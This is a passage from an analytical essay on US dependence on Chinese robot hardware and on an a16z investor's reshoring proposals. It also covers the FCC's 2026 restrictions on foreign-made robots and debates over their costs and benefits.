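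Ciminelli overstates both China's export controls and the gaps in American supply. He told ChinaTalk that China had put an export control on neodymium, "forcing us to buy their full actuator". China's 2025 control lists don't include neodymium itself, and they cover neodymium magnets only when the magnets contain other elements that are listed. He also says that the United States can't process neodymium and has no boron, but MP Materials has separated neodymium in California since 2023, and the state has one of the world's largest boron mines. The gap in dysprosium is real, and he is right that China can restrict more parts than American firms can quickly replace.

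A parts embargo does less immediate harm than an oil embargo, because engines stop without fuel but existing robots keep their magnets. Suppose a country runs 10,000 robots that each last five years. It must replace 2,000 a year, so after a year without new ones it would still have 8,000, provided it can get spare batteries. That leaves time to find other suppliers, if the country has already started looking. In a war, however, an army can lose all its drones within weeks and then depend entirely on new production, so the premise is stronger for weapons than for factories.

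### Whether better AI can make up for missing hardware

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, presented Ciminelli and Knuhtsen with the hopeful American case that American robots might cost 20 percent more but have a much better brain. Ciminelli thinks the cost gap is far larger, and he doesn't see why a robot needs "Einstein-level intelligence" if a rival is 15 times cheaper. He admits that the 15 may sound like an overclaim, and his own example of a $100,000 American humanoid against a $30,000 Unitree with 80 percent of the capability gives a ratio of about three. He also doesn't expect the American lead in AI to last, because Chinese researchers are good at deep learning too.

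His better argument is that intelligence and production capacity are complements. If AI makes thinking abundant, the capacity to turn ideas into goods becomes the scarce input. Discovering a drug doesn't help, he says, if you can't manufacture it. In the simplest case, where every robot needs one body and one copy of a model, a country with 10,000 robot bodies can run at most 10,000 robots, however good the model is.

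But a country can import the hardware. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has never manufactured a car. Most of its fleet has been Jaguar I-Paces, which the contractor Magna built in Austria. Its newer van, the Ojai, comes from Zeekr, a brand of China's Geely, and Waymo adds the sensors and computers in Arizona. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Probably the most successful use of physical AI in America therefore runs on imported vehicles, some of them Chinese, which contradicts the strong reading.

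However, Waymo had a choice of carmakers, and it is also adding Hyundais. A company that wants cheap humanoids today has few options outside China. American humanoid research relies on Unitree, and Knuhtsen warns that a ban would stall that research. Buyers can lose access because of their own government as well as China's. In 2026, for example, the United States introduced new limits on foreign robots.

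The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a deeper version of the buyer's case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by dominating the industry that makes it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by putting machine tools and interchangeable parts to use across many industries. Japan seemed to be winning in electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, yet American firms adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes the difference to a broad supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to each trade.

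Data on factory robots give his theory some support. Singapore has no major robot maker, but it has 818 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, second only to South Korea. None of the ten largest industrial robot companies is American, and the United States buys mostly from Japan and Germany. Yet it had 307 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, compared with 166 in China, according to the federation's figures in the German trade magazine Computer & Automation.

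China is adding far more robots than the United States but about the same number per manufacturing worker, so its higher total doesn't by itself mean that it is overtaking on this measure. China had about 2 million factory robots in 2024, or 166 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, which implies a manufacturing workforce of some 120 million. The 354,000 robots it added in 2025 were about 29 per 10,000 workers. The United States, with nearly 13 million manufacturing workers, added about 30 per 10,000. The comparison depends heavily on who counts as a manufacturing worker. Grant-Chapman and colleagues print both 166 and an older figure for China, 470, which is still in use. If 470 is nearer the truth, China is already well ahead.

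Ding's cases also depend on the adopters being able to get the technology. America can, as long as Japan and Germany keep selling it. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think manufacturers elsewhere may eventually have to rely on Chinese robots or pay a premium for alternatives, which is nearly identical to the weak reading.

### Bottlenecks other than hardware

Will Bitsky, McEntush's colleague on the American Dynamism team, predicted in the same a16z newsletter that data, rather than hardware, would be the main constraint on AI in 2026. Models can learn how people do physical work from records of repair jobs, meter readings and production runs, but industrial firms rarely keep such records. Bitsky thinks companies that already have plants and crews can collect this data at almost no extra cost. That favors countries with the most industrial activity, whether or not they have a robot industry.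 The United States has plenty, but China has more and is also buying thousands of humanoids to generate data. Ciminelli considers Chinese data lower in quality for now but expects it to catch up.

Oliver Hsu, another a16z investor, has written about the gap between robotics research and deployment. A robot that does well in a laboratory is often too unreliable for a customer, because small error rates compound over many steps. If a job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes the job 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4 percent of the time. At 500 jobs a shift, somebody has to sort out about 48 failures. Cheaper actuators wouldn't help much with that, but engineers could learn to prevent failures by putting more robots in real workplaces. A country can get that experience with imported machines.

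McEntush's own writing complicates the claim that countries that cannot build the hardware fall behind. Writing for a16z in 2026, he and John Aguillard call building an autonomous military force "straightforward" and say that most programs will fail at keeping the drones running. They cite the Government Accountability Office's finding that upkeep makes up 70 percent of a weapon system's lifetime cost. The Navy expects to spend about $4.3 billion on 21 uncrewed vessels, excluding other lifetime costs. Boeing did not bid for the follow-on work of operating and maintaining its large undersea drone.

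"Straightforward" is hard to reconcile with his essay of the previous August, in which he called drone motors the most acute near-term production gap in that part of the stack. He may mean only that the Pentagon now has the money and the designs, but the upkeep he describes also requires hardware. He and Aguillard want drones to be expendable, and they warn that commanders will hoard them if replacements arrive slowly. A force that relies on expendable drones needs new motors and batteries throughout a war, when China would be least likely to sell them.

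## What McEntush wants built, and American policy in 2026

In his August 2025 essay, McEntush says what the United States and its allies should build at each layer of the stack.

| Layer | What he wants | How he would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Faster, software-run mining companies, and refining at home or in allied countries | Long-term purchase contracts, price floors, targeted subsidies, export finance, quicker permits |
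| Batteries | A major Western cell maker, and hundreds of gigawatt-hours of American capacity a year | Purchase contracts, subsidies, quicker permits, know-how from allied firms |
| Power electronics | More silicon carbide and gallium nitride production | Policies that create demand, money for research and packaging |
| Motors | A domestic drone-motor industry, plus gearboxes, bearings and encoders | Secure magnet supplies, designs without rare earths where they perform well enough |
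| Computing | An "American TSMC", plus chip packaging and memory | Domestic and allied factories, export controls |

Investors avoid refineries because they take years to build, and by the time one opens, Chinese competitors may have cut prices below its costs. Purchase contracts and price floors reduce that risk by guaranteeing the refinery a customer and a minimum price. In July 2025, a month before the essay, the Pentagon agreed to a ten-year floor of $110 per kilogram for the neodymium-praseodymium that MP Materials produces. If the market price is $60, the government owes the company $50 a kilogram, or $50 million on 1,000 tonnes. Taxpayers therefore pay most when Chinese material is cheapest, which is also when a refinery without support would close.

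McEntush cites the collapse of the European cell maker Northvolt to show that money alone doesn't produce good battery cells. He contrasts it with Tesla's Gigafactory, which reached competitive yields much sooner because Panasonic brought decades of experience. He sees the grid as a large potential market for power electronics. The United States imports 80 percent of its power transformers, and he wants solid-state versions, which use semiconductor switches, to replace the old steel-core kind. The "American TSMC" would be a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. He leaves open whether Intel can become one.

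### Why tariffs, bans and easy subsidies disappoint him

McEntush argues that tariffs and bans alone have not reduced dependence on Chinese batteries because they often just move Chinese production to countries the rules don't cover. A Chinese company can open a plant there with the same machines and chemicals, and its American customers still depend on it. He gives no figures for how often this happens. He proposes building new supply chains with countries such as South Korea, Japan, Mexico and Vietnam, though he still wants to keep export controls on chipmaking equipment and design software.

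In January 2026, McEntush warned about subsidies that protect incumbents or suppress competition. He thinks "industrial policy that rewards presence rather than world-class performance" produces sluggish firms that Asian competitors will beat. This is compatible with the targeted subsidies he recommended in August, but he doesn't say how officials should measure performance. New battery plants usually waste many cells at first, so a strict test could cut off a company that is still learning. South Korea's government faced a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s and tied cheap credit to export targets, which let foreign customers judge the goods.

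### Designers and their suppliers

McEntush wants product companies to design the whole system and its most important modules, then hand a specification for a motor driver or flight controller to a supplier that can produce it quickly from familiar parts. He does not want an industry of giants that make everything. BYD, by contrast, makes most of its Seal sedan itself. SpaceX is closer to his ideal than its reputation suggests. It builds engines, tanks and custom avionics because no supplier could meet its schedules, but it buys power chips from STMicro and modems from Samsung. Its suppliers know that it can replace them, because it has brought work in-house before.

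Specialized suppliers can spread fixed costs over many customers. Suppose the tooling for a motor line costs $5 million. A startup that makes 1,000 robots with 20 motors each needs 20,000 motors, so it would pay $250 per motor for tooling. A supplier with ten such customers would make 200,000 motors and pay $25 per motor. The saving depends on the customers accepting much the same motor, and so far humanoid makers don't.

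McEntush's American success stories, Tesla and SpaceX, both grew by bringing work in-house, but he says the country can't count on finding "a hundred more Elons". He objects when a lack of suppliers forces companies to make their own parts, because startups lose speed and focus that way. He still recommends vertical integration for mining companies and praises Base Power's plan to move into making components.

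Suppliers and customers also have to appear together, since neither can grow without the other. McEntush suggests using software to link highly automated factories across the country, and inviting foreign firms to set up production in the United States so that Americans can learn from them. His example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which local officials helped the company open in under a year. Chinese suppliers improved by meeting Tesla's standards.

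### From refining to modules

Between the two essays, McEntush changed his emphasis on what America lacks. In August he wrote that "the real leverage sits in the midstream", meaning refining. In January he wrote that materials and basic components were for the most part "increasingly available", and that modules were the missing layer. Both can be true, because a company may find Chinese magnets easy to buy until Beijing stops selling them. But the August view implies spending on refineries, while the January view implies spending on factories that make motors, inverters and battery packs, possibly from imported materials.

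He doesn't explain the change. By January China had only suspended its broader rare-earth controls, so "increasingly available" was a generous description of a supply that depended on a truce. There is still a good argument for starting with modules, because an American magnet plant needs motor makers to sell to. But a motor factory can't run without magnets, so the country would have to build both kinds of plant. McEntush warned in August that working on the layers separately "only shifts bottlenecks".

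### The FCC's limits on foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market unless the Department of War approves them. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) puts these robots on its Covered List, which makes them ineligible for authorization. An interagency group convened by the White House had sent the FCC a security determination on July 27, and the law required the commission to act on it.

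The rule covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any dock, can operate at a distance from a person, and have sensors, a network connection and controlling software, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse vehicles qualify, and K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) also lists robot vacuums and lawn mowers. Fixed factory arms, medical devices and underwater devices are exempt, as are drones and connected cars, which have their own rules. The FCC (2026) says in a fact sheet that people can keep using robots they own, shops can keep selling models it has already authorized, and the rule doesn't affect federal purchases.

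A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the 65 percent threshold applies through 2028 and rises to 75 percent in 2029. The 65 percent requirement is already in force, although some press reports date it to 2028.

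For a robot with $30,000 of parts, foreign components must therefore cost less than $10,500, or $7,500 from 2029. Actuators typically account for 40 to 60 percent of the total, or $12,000 to $18,000, so the maker can't import all of them. But the FCC took its test from the Buy American rules for government purchases, which normally classify a component by where it was made, regardless of where its parts came from. An actuator assembled in Ohio around Chinese magnets would then count as fully domestic. On that reading, the rule encourages the module manufacturing that McEntush found missing in January but does little for the refining he stressed in August.

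American policy differs most from McEntush's proposals in how it treats allies. Sidley points out that parts from allied countries don't count as domestic, so a Japanese reducer lowers a robot's score as much as a Chinese one. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) reports that American humanoid makers are turning away from Chinese suppliers while Taiwanese firms move from single parts to complete actuator modules. Taiwanese actuators would protect an American robot maker against a Chinese embargo, but wouldn't help it reach 65 percent domestic content.

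Morrison Foerster mentions an exception that could weaken the rule considerably. The component-cost test doesn't apply to commercial off-the-shelf products, so a robot assembled in America from Chinese parts might pass. But a product normally needs substantial sales to count as off-the-shelf, and a new model can't have any before the FCC authorizes it, so it is unclear which robots could use the exception.

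Makers of foreign robots have until January 1, 2028, to apply for the Department of War's approval. They must submit plans for American hiring, factory space and investment, and report on them every quarter. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers. These conditions make the rule an industrial policy as well as a security measure. Robert Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the components company Novanta, told Manufacturing Dive that the rule's "ultimate purpose" was to encourage domestic production.

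The listing was still in force in late October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FCC had just granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a robot it had already authorized. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the recipient as Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories. McEntush thinks Intel might become the American TSMC.

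### Supporters and critics of the rule

Supporters say the government acted in time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* argues that foreign robots were not yet as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment was in networks, and that American makers now have a protected market. The security concern has some basis. Sidley notes that a flaw discovered in 2026 exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots. In Koetsier's *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (2026), Gavin Kenneally, chief executive of Ghost Robotics, calls spyware on Chinese robots in the United States "an active fact". His company makes robot dogs and would benefit from Unitree's absence.

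University laboratories have the most immediate reason to object. The Association for Advancing Automation, an American industry group, found in a July survey that 28 of 31 research papers led by US universities relied on Unitree robots, according to 陈, 卓 and 任 (2026) in *硬件短板让美国机器人行业担忧*, published by China's state-run Global Times. They don't explain how the association chose the papers, and 31 is a small sample. Laboratories can still buy Unitree's current models, but the company has warned investors that the rule may keep out future ones, according to Ma (2026) in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*. The rule will therefore hinder researchers more as today's robots become outdated.

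Startups that build products on foreign robots face the same problem, and those that build their own machines may struggle to find parts. An executive at Persona AI, which makes industrial humanoids, said American companies were already competing for scarce components before the rule. Koetsier reports a forecast by the market researcher IDC that US humanoid volumes could be 41 percent lower by 2027 and 58 percent lower by 2030. He also reports research by OpenMind, a robot-software company, suggesting that a $50,000 robot could end up costing $150,000. OpenMind's chief executive has cited the 2.85 ratio in the Optimus estimate discussed earlier, so the $150,000 figure is probably not independent evidence.

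Samuel Reeves, chief executive of FORT Robotics, objects that the rule needlessly hurts allies. Brad Porter of the robot maker Cobot calls it a sensible first step but warns that "protection and leadership are different things". An official at the Global Electronics Association told Nikkei Asia that companies hesitate to invest when the next administration can reverse a policy. A ten-year price floor is harder to reverse because it is a contract.

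McEntush's two main essays predate the rule, so they contain no verdict on it.

### What reshoring costs and what it buys

The economic case against reshoring is that a country becomes poorer by making goods that others would sell it more cheaply. Robots are tools, so higher prices also hurt the factories and warehouses that would have used them. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that protection from the American tariffs of 2018 helped manufacturing employment slightly, but more expensive inputs and foreign retaliation reduced it by more.

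Advocates of reshoring treat the extra cost as insurance. Suppose domestic drone motors cost the country $20 million a year more than imports, and losing those imports in a crisis would cause $1 billion in damage. If domestic production prevented all of that damage, it would be worth the extra money whenever the chance of a cutoff exceeded 2 percent a year. A single drone company would rarely pay for this protection because most of the benefit goes to others, which is a reason for the government to pay. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, made a similar security argument to the Commerce Department about factory robots, warning that cheap Chinese machines could make the United States dependent on China just as weapons production becomes more automated.

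The insurance argument is much stronger for drone motors than for robot vacuums. Insurance doesn't always require an American factory, since a Korean supplier or a stockpile of magnets might provide most of the protection for less money.

### What a16z stands to gain

McEntush's firm would profit from much of what he recommends. In August he presented three companies it has backed, Base Power, KoBold Metals and Mariana Minerals, as models for their industries. The firm has also invested in Diode, his example of a promising American circuit-board supplier, and in Anduril, Saronic, Castelion and SpaceX, which he lists among the companies that would fail without the stack. It has since invested in Chariot Defense and in Heron Power, which makes the kind of solid-state transformer he had called for. It also has a $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund.

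This bears on what he emphasizes, but it doesn't make his claims false, and readers can check CATL's market share for themselves. Venture capitalists profit from young companies that grow quickly, so they have reason to look for gaps a startup could fill and to favor contracts a startup could win. His warning about subsidies for incumbents is sound, but it also suits a firm that invests in their challengers. He says much less about remedies that don't need a startup, such as training machinists.

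### What the essays leave out about AI

Both essays treat building AI-controlled machines, including weapons, as a race to win. In the August essay, McEntush wants the United States to remain "the world's technology and military superpower", and he lists hypersonic missiles and unmanned vessels alongside home batteries. In the January essay, he writes that the next war will depend on drones, electronic warfare and hardened computers. Neither essay discusses whether the AI will do what its operators intend, when a person should have to approve an attack, or how to stop a machine that makes a mistake.

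McEntush comes closest to addressing mistakes by the AI model when he says that hardware should support deterministic control, meaning that the same command always produces the same response. That makes a motor predictable, but it doesn't help if the model chooses the wrong target. The omission matters because he expects language models to turn people's intentions directly into motion, where an error can injure someone.

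The FCC's rule doesn't fill this gap. Its definition of a robot mentions AI models, but Sidley notes that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. If an American-made robot passes the component-cost test, the listing doesn't restrict which model controls it.
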